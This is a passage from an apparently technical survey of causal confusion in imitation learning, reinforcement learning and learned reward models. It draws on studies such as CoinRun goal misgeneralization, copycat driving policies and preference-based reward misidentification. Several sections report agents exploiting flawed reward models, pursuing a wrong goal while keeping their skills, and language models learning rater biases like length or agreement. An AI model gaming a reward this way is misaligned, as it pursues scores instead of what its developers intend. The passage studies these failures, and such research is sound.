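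Some of the reported results contradict each other. For Y = X² plus noise, which is not one-to-one, one table counts all 30 runs as correct and another counts all 10 as wrong. Tamim explains that the reverse network quickly learns to output zero, so it converges within about 25 steps. But always outputting zero leaves an error of 1, which is 20 times the convergence threshold. Until someone replicates the 96% figure, it is weak evidence that real causes are faster to learn from.

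### Simple predictors and simple explanations

A preference for simplicity can identify the cause when the true mechanism gives the shorter description of all the variables together. If B is A plus independent uniform noise, as in the LiNGAM example, a learner that compares the lengths of the complete descriptions will correctly choose A → B. The description for B → A is longer because it also has to specify how the noise varies with B.

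Training a classifier doesn't involve comparing causal explanations, because the loss depends only on how well the inputs predict the label. A preference for short rules favours identifying cows by the background, because "grass means cow" is a shorter rule than any description of a cow's shape.

Exceptions ought to reverse this, since a rule with a long list of exceptions takes more space to write down than a rule about shape. But in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% feature, networks kept the simple rule and apparently memorised many of the exceptions, even though six cut-offs on another feature would have explained every example. Gradient descent can therefore settle on a rule that is easy to reach in the first steps even when another rule describes the data more briefly.

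How easily training reaches a rule also depends on how the input presents each feature. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the circle in their pictures, the network relied on it more, even though the circle's size had nothing to do with the label. A developer who knows which feature is the cause can use the same effect, for example by making the animal larger in every training photograph.

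## Experiments on learning by imitation

In imitation learning, the easiest feature to learn is often one that reveals the expert's previous action. Experts rarely change their action from one moment to the next, so a network can predict the next action accurately by repeating the last one. A policy that does this fails once it has to choose for itself when to change actions.

### Why a brake light can make a worse driver

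De Haan and colleagues imagine two drivers with identical networks, both trained by imitation. Driver A learns from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Driver B learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road, because A brakes only when the light is already on.

The light is an effect of braking, but it still predicts braking. If the expert braked a moment ago for a pedestrian, the light is on, and the expert is probably still braking because the pedestrian is still there.

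Some made-up figures show how training leads to the mistake. Suppose half of all frames have a pedestrian ahead, and the expert brakes in exactly those frames. The situation stays the same from one frame to the next 98% of the time, and the network can tell from the road whether there is a pedestrian 95% of the time. The light shows whether the expert braked in the previous frame, so it predicts the current action with 98% accuracy, against 95% for the road. A network that combines the two correctly computes

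P(brake | light off, pedestrian seen) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.28

If the network always takes the more probable action, it doesn't brake. The light stays off, so the next frame gives 0.28 again, and the car never brakes, however long the pedestrian stands there. This is the same self-delusion as in the two-box game, and here the unlit light records the network's own action.

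The lowest possible loss is 0.07 bits per frame with the light visible and 0.29 bits with it covered, so covering the light makes the predictions worse. But it makes the driver better, because a driver that goes by the road alone brakes in 95% of the frames with a pedestrian. A lower loss therefore doesn't mean better driving here, and more demonstrations would only bring the network's estimate closer to 0.28.

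If the network could recognise pedestrians perfectly, the road alone would predict every action. The light would still predict the action correctly in 98% of frames, a near tie, but only the road would do so in the remaining 2%. Whether more data helps an imitator depends largely on which of these situations its task resembles.

### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five standard tasks: MountainCar (a car has to get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the confounded version of each task, the imitator's input also included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a white numeral in the corner of the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, or the screen had no numeral.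 The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. With the original inputs, the policies' reward approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With the confounded inputs, the policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did.

In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the other policy but earned less reward. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted policy would predict new demonstrations badly. A developer who chose between the two policies by validation loss would choose the one that played worse.

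The effect also appears when nobody has deliberately added a cue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive by imitation in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using overhead images. One version also received the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
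| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts, so lower is better. For a choice among separate actions it can't be below 1, so these figures are presumably logarithms. The driver with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far. The collision counts vary too much to be very informative. The comparison also doesn't show which information in the history the network used. The previous action is a plausible candidate, mainly because the experiments with the planted cue changed only that cue and produced the same pattern.

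De Haan and colleagues found that statistical tests on MountainCar demonstrations did not identify the true causes of the expert's actions. They measured how many bits of information each input carries about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the previous action carried 0.65. A standard method of causal discovery then measures how much information each input adds once the previous observation and action are known. The true causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the previous action added 0.027, so the method would identify none of them as a cause. It fails because the car's new state follows exactly from its old state and the last action, and therefore adds almost no information to them, which violates the faithfulness assumption.

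### One policy for every possible set of causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then experiment to find the right set. With n inputs, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 8 for the three inputs of MountainCar but about a billion for the 30 numbers that represent a Pong screen.

A single network covers all of them. For each training example, the algorithm draws a random list G of n ones and zeros, sets the inputs marked 0 to zero, and gives the network the remaining inputs and G. The network learns to predict the expert's action from whichever inputs it gets. After training, a developer can choose a policy by fixing G. For the brake-light driver, G would be 1 for the features of the road and 0 for the light.

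The search for the right G can use either of two kinds of experiment:

- In trial runs, the algorithm picks a G, lets that policy play a whole episode and records the total reward. It fits a linear model of how reward depends on which inputs are included, and then favours the inputs with high weights when it picks the next G.
- In expert queries, the algorithm collects situations in which the candidate policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do in them. A pedestrian ahead with the light off would be one such situation. It then favours the sets of inputs whose policies match the expert's answers.

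The linear model has only one weight per input, plus a constant, so the algorithm doesn't have to try a billion policies. But the model assumes that each input's contribution to the score adds to the others'.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes and closed most of the gap in reward within tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains a policy until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Trial runs also raised reward in all three Atari games. In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policies did as well as policies trained without the numeral.

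Querying the expert helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think it failed on Atari because agreement with the expert does not perfectly predict reward.

Both methods need more than the original demonstrations, as the proofs about observation would suggest. One needs rewards, and the other needs an expert who can answer queries.

The method also needs disentangled inputs, in which each number describes one feature of the situation. If every number contains part of the previous action, no choice of G can remove that action and keep everything else. For the Atari games, a separate network compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to be disentangled, which lowered performance somewhat. To test how much disentanglement matters, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to the three MountainCar inputs, so that each number became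 a mixture of all three. After 30 trial episodes, the reward was −145 with the mixed inputs and −137 with the separate ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −165 with the mixed inputs and −140 with the separate ones.

### Asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes

DAgger, the older algorithm that also uses an expert, keeps all the inputs and adds training data. In each round, the cloned policy acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset.

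The pedestrian example shows why it works and why one round may not be enough. Suppose pedestrians come and go as before, whatever the car does. The first clone never brakes, so the light is off in every frame of its run, and the expert's answers depend only on the pedestrians. Once these frames make up a little over 3% of the data, the probability of braking when the light is off and a pedestrian is in view rises above one half.

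The retrained car now brakes, which turns the light on, and then never releases the brake. In the original demonstrations, the probability of braking when the light is on and the road appears clear is 0.72. The first clone's run contains no such frames to correct this, but a second round supplies them.

DAgger may need to query the expert many times. De Haan and colleagues found that it took hundreds of queries to reach good rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, far more than their own method. DAgger can also be impractical for safety reasons. They point out that nobody can put a human driver into every dangerous situation that a half-trained clone might reach.

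### Cars that do not restart

The car that never releases its brake is a simple version of what Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their networks, trained to imitate driving demonstrations, received a single camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "take the next right". In the demonstrations, a stationary car, such as one waiting at a red light, almost always stays stationary in the next frame. The network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so after a stop the car often doesn't set off again.

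One study trained driving models on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of demonstrations from an automated expert in the driving simulator CARLA. It measured the share of test episodes that failed because the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds. This share rose with the amount of training data. In most test conditions, the models trained on 10 hours had the highest success rate.

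This is what one would expect from a misleading loss, but a lack of variety in the data could also explain it. All 100 hours came from one small simulated town, so extra hours mostly repeated common situations. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the poor results to variety growing too slowly as data is added. The experiment can't show how much a larger and more varied dataset would have helped.

As a partial remedy, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This encourages the network to extract visual cues related to speed, such as traffic lights and free space ahead, instead of relying on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

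Two drivers trained on the same data with different random seeds also failed in different ways. One had more collisions, while the other stopped so often that it ran out of time. The demonstrations evidently did not determine how readily a driver should brake.

In later work, *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) replaces the speed prediction with a causal learning method. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) identifies a related difficulty. When a model observes more about its own state, such as its speed or previous commands, the demonstrations cover the possible combinations more thinly, so the car is more likely to reach a combination that was rare in training.

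### Copycat policies

Two successive images may be enough for a network to infer the last action, even when the input contains no light, speedometer or record of actions. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use the term "copycat" for a policy that exploits this. They argue that copycats arise when the expert's successive actions correlate strongly and the history reveals those actions.

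One example is a demonstration in which a car waits at a red light and then drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one at which the light changes, but on the road it would wait forever. Simplicity bias also favours this policy, because repeating an action is a far simpler rule than interpreting traffic.

To detect copying, they trained clones of expert policies on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks. They then measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clones were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks, with prediction error about 8 times lower in Hopper and nearly 40 times lower in Humanoid. Some clones in HalfCheetah never started moving.

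Across the six tasks, the clones that were more predictable relative to their expert also earned a smaller share of the expert's reward. This correlation is limited evidence that copying does harm, because a robot that has fallen over for some other reason may also move predictably. Better evidence is that performance improved when Wen and colleagues discouraged copying.

They trained the policy alongside an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and penalised the policy when the adversary succeeded. Penalising all information about the previous action would also discourage the policy from keeping information it needs to predict the next action, which is usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the policy is penalised only for additional information about the previous one.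 While the car is waiting or cruising, the previous action can already be inferred from the next one, and the representation can add little. When the light turns green, the two actions differ, and the penalty discourages copying.

Wen and colleagues report significant improvements on various tasks without any new interaction with the environment or the expert. Their method relies instead on outside knowledge, since the designer has to know in advance that the previous action is the problem. They also note that de Haan and colleagues' experiments all concerned this one kind of confusion, though the graph search could in principle deal with others.

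### Start states, markers and spoken instructions

The first moment of a demonstration has no previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use this to find the misleading inputs in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023). They randomize the starting state before each demonstration, which many laboratories can already do. In the driving example, they would place pedestrians at random before the expert takes over, so that the state of the brake light at that moment is unrelated to where the pedestrians are.

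Pfrommer and colleagues' algorithm keeps an input if it depends on some part of the starting state that the expert's next few actions also depend on. Otherwise, it hides the input from the policy. The test has to use the starting state because nearly all later observations share earlier causes and therefore correlate with one another. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost surely never hides an input that affects the expert, though it may keep some that don't.

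Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which part of the image displayed the expert's last action. One task was to balance a pole on a cart, with a coloured square as the display, and the other was to move a two-jointed arm to a target. The resulting policies did much better than those trained by ordinary behaviour cloning. In the pole task, they came close to policies trained with the display manually masked, but in the arm task a gap remained. Pfrommer and colleagues think this is because the compressed image didn't separate the display cleanly from the arm. The method works without a reward or further queries to the expert, but it still depends on disentangled inputs.

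In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) get the missing information from the human teacher. In their example, someone teaches a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always has a bowl beside it. Suppose the cup is always 20 cm to the right of the bowl. "Go to the cup", "go 20 cm to the right of the bowl" and any weighted average of the two fit all the demonstrations exactly. If someone later moves the bowl 30 cm further away, a robot that has learned to weight the two equally misses the cup by 15 cm.

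Dai and colleagues prove that, for linear policies, such correlations leave infinitely many solutions, regardless of the number of demonstrations. They state this for any correlation between inputs, but it holds only when one input is an exact linear function of others. If the bowl's position varies even slightly relative to the cup, noiseless demonstrations determine a single solution, though others fit almost as well.

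In this method, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the important objects and describes the task aloud. One network learns from images in which everything except the marked or mentioned objects is blacked out. A second network learns to extract the same features from ordinary images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions after training.

One experiment tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a red block. In the demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, the arm trained with this method almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while arms trained with five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

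This difference doesn't measure causal confusion alone, because a policy can fail in the middle of the table either by relying on the wrong object or by having no training examples from there. Dai and colleagues' method also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position. Most of the rival methods didn't use these images, so some of the advantage may come from training with the block in more places.

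### Larger models and more data

The remedies so far add information or change the inputs. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, suggest that ordinary behaviour cloning may improve enough with scale to work without them. They collected over 8,300 hours of people playing more than 40 video games, including Doom, Quake and Minecraft, and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to predict the players' key presses and mouse movements.

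The models receive both the images and the player's previous actions, so they can learn to simply repeat those actions. Yue and colleagues kept the previous actions as input because this made the play look more human, with keys held down over several frames. They saw pronounced causal confusion when they had only a small amount of data.

They first studied a small version of the brake-light problem. The input says whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake was on in the previous step, and it also includes three random numbers. The expert brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Yue and colleagues measured each network by

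c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that relies on the light has a negative c, and a perfect driver has an infinite c. All networks with at least one nonlinear layer approached the correct policy, and deeper ones did so faster.

The task is a near tie because the obstacle predicts braking perfectly and the light predicts it almost perfectly. If obstacles and the gaps between them each last 50 steps, the light is wrong in 2% of steps. Like the animals on the wrong background, these exceptions gradually push the weights towards the true cause. If someone deleted every step at which an obstacle appears or disappears, the light and the obstacle would always agree, and neither depth nor more data could separate them. If the obstacle sensor were unreliable, as in the pedestrian example, using the light would give a lower loss, and more data would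 only strengthen the model's reliance on it.

In a toy experiment, Yue and colleagues found that a linear policy made no progress, which is odd because a correct linear policy exists. The usual log loss has no local minima in which a linear policy could get stuck, and the obstacle alone is enough to tell the two actions apart, so gradient descent should eventually rely on it. The failure may be due to the step size or the length of training.

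For the large models, they used a different measure, which they call a causality score. It takes a stretch of play and replaces some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, leaving the record of actions unchanged. The score adds up how much the model's predictions change:

score = Σ KL(f(o, a), f(õ, a))

Here f(o, a) is the prediction from the original images o and actions a, and õ are the altered images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A pure copycat scores 0 because it ignores the images.

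Yue and colleagues trained models of four sizes on fractions of a dataset of about 500 million frames. They scored each model at the point in training where its loss on held-out play was lowest. Scores generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. The size comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, since the 600-million-parameter model has 9 layers and the 300-million-parameter one has 20.

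The score measures how sensitive a model is to images, not whether it responds to the right things in them. De Haan and colleagues' brake light is part of the image, so a driving model that relied on it would change its predictions when someone swapped the frames, and would score well. The measure c from the toy task avoids this problem because it compares the true cause directly with the misleading cue.

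The score also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a model chooses between two keys, and altering the images reverses its preference. If its probability for one key falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 1.8, but if it falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the divergence is 4.5. Overfitted networks are often overconfident, which may be why scores kept rising after the models had begun to overfit.

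Results in actual play were less regular than the scores. In a simple shooting game, hits scored minus hits received were 24, 21, 28 and 37 from the smallest model to the largest. In a hovercraft race, average lap times were 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds. Each figure is an average of only three runs. In blind comparisons of game recordings, judges preferred the largest model, although they were members of the research team.

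In one Quake maze, pressing three red buttons unlocks a door. None of the models reliably learned why players press them, and without an instruction the models consistently failed to press all three. Button presses take up very little of a recording, so a model can imitate almost all of it well and still leave the door locked. The written instruction "press the red button" substantially raised the success rate.

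Yue and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with Codevilla and colleagues' driving study, in which more data left more cars stuck. But Yue and colleagues measured the sensitivity of predictions, while the driving study measured the failures of cars in use. The cars also saw one image at a time and trained in one town, while the game models saw up to 200 steps of history from dozens of games. A longer and more varied record is more likely to reveal what the player was reacting to. The training loss, which might otherwise favor the wrong explanation, can then be nearly equal for the right and wrong ones, and further training resolves the near tie.

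Besides scale, the game data also had human corrections as a remedy. Under 1% of the data came from people who took over when a trained model got stuck, a method Yue and colleagues took from DAgger. In the pedestrian example, corrections had to make up about 3% of the frames to change the driver's decision, but a smaller share could be enough where the original data already nearly favour the right action.

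## Experiments on reinforcement learning and learned rewards

Trial and error shows a reinforcement learner which actions earn reward, but not which features of the world the reward depends on. The best-known experiment on this problem uses the platform game CoinRun.

### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin without touching monsters or other obstacles. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is always at the far right, and the character earns reward only by collecting it.

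In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, until they reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often, because the coin tends to lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a policy that picked at random among three ways of moving right. Armstrong and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand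 wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

The coin causes the reward, and reaching the end of the level is only correlated with it. In training, an agent that reaches the end always gets the reward. If someone moves the coin and the agent runs past it to the end, it gets nothing. The agent can't discover this during training because touching the coin finishes the level, so it never reaches the end without having collected the coin. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" therefore fit the training data equally well, and "reach the end" is apparently easier to learn.

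When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more random levels helped further. If always moving right collects 55.5% of randomly placed coins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, an agent that does so loses only about 0.02 × 0.445 = 0.9% of the available training reward. That small loss breaks the exact tie between seeking the coin and always moving right, so training can favor seeking the coin.

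*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. The trained agent also collected coins placed elsewhere. This is more surprising than the 2% result because the training levels also fit the rule "go to the last fifth of the level and look for a coin there", yet the inductive bias favoured the right explanation.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The agent went to that corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Nobody has a general rule for how much variety is enough to prevent this.

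### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it went to the wrong place. An agent that had lost its skill might instead have got stuck, fallen into lava or wandered at random when a level looked unfamiliar. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun agent's kind of failure goal misgeneralization. They argue that it can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about bad outcomes that an incompetent one would never reach.

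They also propose a way to tell the two failures apart. They calculate how probable a given path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with occasional random moves, and how probable it would be if the agent were only reacting to whatever was in front of it. In a grid world, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path straight to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 7% for an agent that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, so the test shows that the calculation works on clear cases. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

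"Reach the end" is itself ambiguous, because it could mean moving right or finding the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it was following the rule "move right".

The network also contained a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, before the agent had passed through. Its predictions did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Although the two parts shared most of their layers, their outputs implied different, incorrect causes of reward, so anyone who inspected only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

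In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. It isn't clear that this was a mistake, since nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered. The designers' intention would determine which choice was right, but the agent had no access to it.

In another of their experiments, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key led to another reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned a true effect of collecting keys, but not that the effect depends on having a chest left to open. So although this experiment looks similar,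 it isn't a tie between a cause and a correlate.

### Whether exploration resolves the confusion

In the CoinRun training levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent cannot learn by exploring which of the two earns the reward. In other environments, the agent could test whether a feature causes the reward or only correlates with it, but it never does.

Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, show that causal confusion also occurs in agents that collect their own data, if they explore too little. This affects even some algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees, which ensure that, with high probability, the agent acts almost optimally in all but a limited number of steps. These guarantees apply to reward in the training environment, where a confused policy can also be almost optimal. Lyle and colleagues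 propose an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting on them, and report that it avoided confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks.

An agent that learns only from recorded data can't explore, but it can train on some parts of the data more than others. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether this reduces causal confusion in a small traffic world based on one by Lyle. The agent drives in a line of cars and must obey a traffic light. A yellow tile in the corner lights up whenever the car in front has stopped, like a brake light. Stopping when the tile is lit and driving otherwise is correct in 98% of the data, but it fails when the agent is first in line at a red light.

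Gupta and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to estimate how much better each action is than the alternatives. The algorithm then trained more often on recorded steps where the networks' estimates differed. In the traffic world, agents trained on uniformly chosen steps needed four times as many updates with the tile as without it. Agents that trained more often on the steps with differing estimates learned about as fast with the tile as the uniformly trained agents did without it.

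Another experiment used a maze in which the goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in 200. Training that concentrated on disputed steps matched the best result of uniform sampling in half the time, but the final rewards were similar. In the car-racing game Enduro, with the previous action displayed on the screen, the same method raised the best reward by about 40%. Agents trained this way did better with 70% of the log than uniformly trained agents did with all of it.

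In all these cases, the competing explanations fit the data almost equally well, and the method works by finding the rare examples that distinguish them sooner than they would otherwise be found. It also needs networks that disagree on those examples. Gupta and colleagues found that an ensemble of ten networks selected more useful data than an ensemble of three. Networks that share a simplicity bias, like those in Shah and colleagues' experiments, might hardly disagree.

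This kind of causal confusion doesn't always occur. Gupta and colleagues displayed the previous action in 20 Atari games, and this caused harm in only a few. They chose Enduro because the harm was consistent there.

Armstrong and colleagues used outside information to choose between two explanations that fit the CoinRun reward equally well. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. From the images, an algorithm constructed two candidate explanations of the original reward, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person then chose between two pictures, one typical of each explanation. After further training on the chosen explanation, the agent collected 71.7% of the coins. An agent that pursued the average of both explanations, with no human choice, collected 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary and the result comes from a single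 game, so it needs independent confirmation.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

In CoinRun, the reward was correct. For many tasks nobody can write down a correct reward, so developers train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of examples, and the policy learns to earn a high score from this model. Causal confusion can then arise in the reward model, which can be wrong about what people value, or in the policy, which can misgeneralise even if the reward model is right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the reward model's error reward confusion.

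Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in simulated robots. In one task, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In another, an arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and in a third it scratches an itch on the patient's arm. Each task has a known true reward. The researchers recorded attempts by an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and labelled each pair of attempts by which had the higher true reward. If r(A) is the reward model's total score for attempt A, the model's probability that B is better than A is

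P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, followed by the success rate of the policy trained on that model. The last column is the success rate of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
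|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 93.9%, 4.0% | 96.2%, 5.3% | 96.6%, 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 5.7% | 96.0%, 43.7% | 97.6%, 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 86.9%, 0.0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1.3% | 97.0% |

When trained on the most data, the reward models scored the failing policies higher than the good ones. In the feeding task, the learned reward was 277 for the policy trained on it and 124 for the policy trained on the true reward. The failing policies were therefore maximising the learned reward successfully, but it differed from the true reward.

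More comparisons helped considerably in the feeding task but hardly at all in the other two. In the reaching task, the policy's average true reward was worse with 52,326 comparisons than with 780, although its success rate was slightly higher. The amount of data also grew less than the number of comparisons, because the researchers compared every attempt with every other. The 52,326 comparisons come from only 324 attempts, and the 780 from 40.

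The reaching task is the clearest case of causal confusion. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints. The reward model's input also included joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward, but faster movement happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the data. The trained arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 per unit of speed and speeds in the recorded attempts stay below 5. Speed then adds at most 0.5 to the score, which rarely changes the outcome of a comparison, but a policy that spins at a speed of 100 gains 10. Policy training searches for the situations that the reward model scores highest, so a mistake that barely affects the comparisons can determine what the policy does.

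When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance in the reaching task improved drastically, and removing more of them improved it further. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose slightly, so the data contained some evidence against those inputs.

In the feeding task, the reward model learned the wrong relationship between the reward and one of its real causes, the spoon's position. The true reward rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. While the spoon is in front of the face, both rules rank its positions the same way. Few recorded attempts went behind the head, where the two rules disagree. The learned rule gives its highest scores there, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the head. Removing irrelevant inputs doesn't help with this error, because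 the spoon's position is relevant.

Other changes to the data produced worse policies. When the simulated raters made random errors, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, the policies were far worse, even though the reward models were at least as accurate on held-out comparisons as those trained on perfect labels. When the input to the feeding model omitted what happened to the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy with the same limited input still succeeded 99% of the time if it trained on the true reward.

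The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the table, presumably because the reward network was larger. Tien and colleagues report that larger networks steadily helped in the feeding task with the largest dataset, but generally not elsewhere. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, training on the two larger datasets produced roughly correct reward models. So the failure depends on the task and the network, and we can't tell from these experiments how common it is.

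Two obvious remedies failed. In the first, the researchers repeatedly compared the latest policy's attempts with one another and with older attempts, retraining the reward model each time. After 50 rounds, the reward model's accuracy was still high, but the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising because the method resembles DAgger and should expose the reward model to the situations it gets wrong. The second remedy reduced the policy's reward when it reached situations unlike those in the original comparisons. This made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the network that measured the difference.

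Adding an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched successfully did help in the scratching task. The existing inputs already contained all the information needed to work this out, but the reward model had not learned to combine it.

### Reward models for language models

Developers also use reward models to train language models. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict the choice, usually with the same formula as in the robot experiments. Good answers may tend to be longer, have a certain format, or agree with the person who asked. A reward model can then learn to give higher scores for these features themselves, and the language model will learn to produce them.

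*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that adds artificial comparisons to the reward model's training data. Some earlier methods required the developer to list the misleading features in advance, whereas Crome starts from the features that ought to matter. A separate language model lists these features, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or degrade one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

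The second kind of artificial comparison pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Suppose both answers are about photosynthesis, one is 200 words longer, and the question is about train times. Both answers are useless, so the correct label is a tie. If the reward model gives one extra point per 100 words, it scores the longer answer two points higher and gives it a 0.88 probability of being preferred. Its loss on this pair is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Training therefore reduces the weight on length, even if nobody has identified length as a problem.

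Srivastava and colleagues keep only the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. They report that their method, Crome, raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning.

These gains are in accuracy on comparisons, but Tien and colleagues' robots failed even with reward models that were over 90% accurate. A harder test is to have a language model write N answers and let the reward model choose the best. As N grows, so does the chance that one answer has a rare flaw that the reward model scores highly. Crome's advantage persisted as N grew, on questions about safety and mathematics as well as on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning is a harder test still, because the language model learns what scores well.

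Some competing explanations also fit the artificial pairs equally well. A reward model could satisfy the tie labels by giving all off-topic answers the same score, yet still reward length in answers that fit the question. The rewritten answers may not correct this, because making an answer clearer or more complete can also make it longer. Crome also relies on a language model to list the important features. If that model includes a confident tone, Crome will train the reward model to prefer confident answers.

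### Mistaking what raters value and learning their biases

A reward model that favours long answers may or may not reflect what its raters value. Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 65% of recorded comparisons. To test whether length caused these choices, an experimenter pads a set of answers without adding information and asks the same raters to choose between the original and padded versions. If they choose the padded version half the time, length does not affect their approval and is only correlated with something that does. In that case, a reward model that favours the padded version is causally confused.

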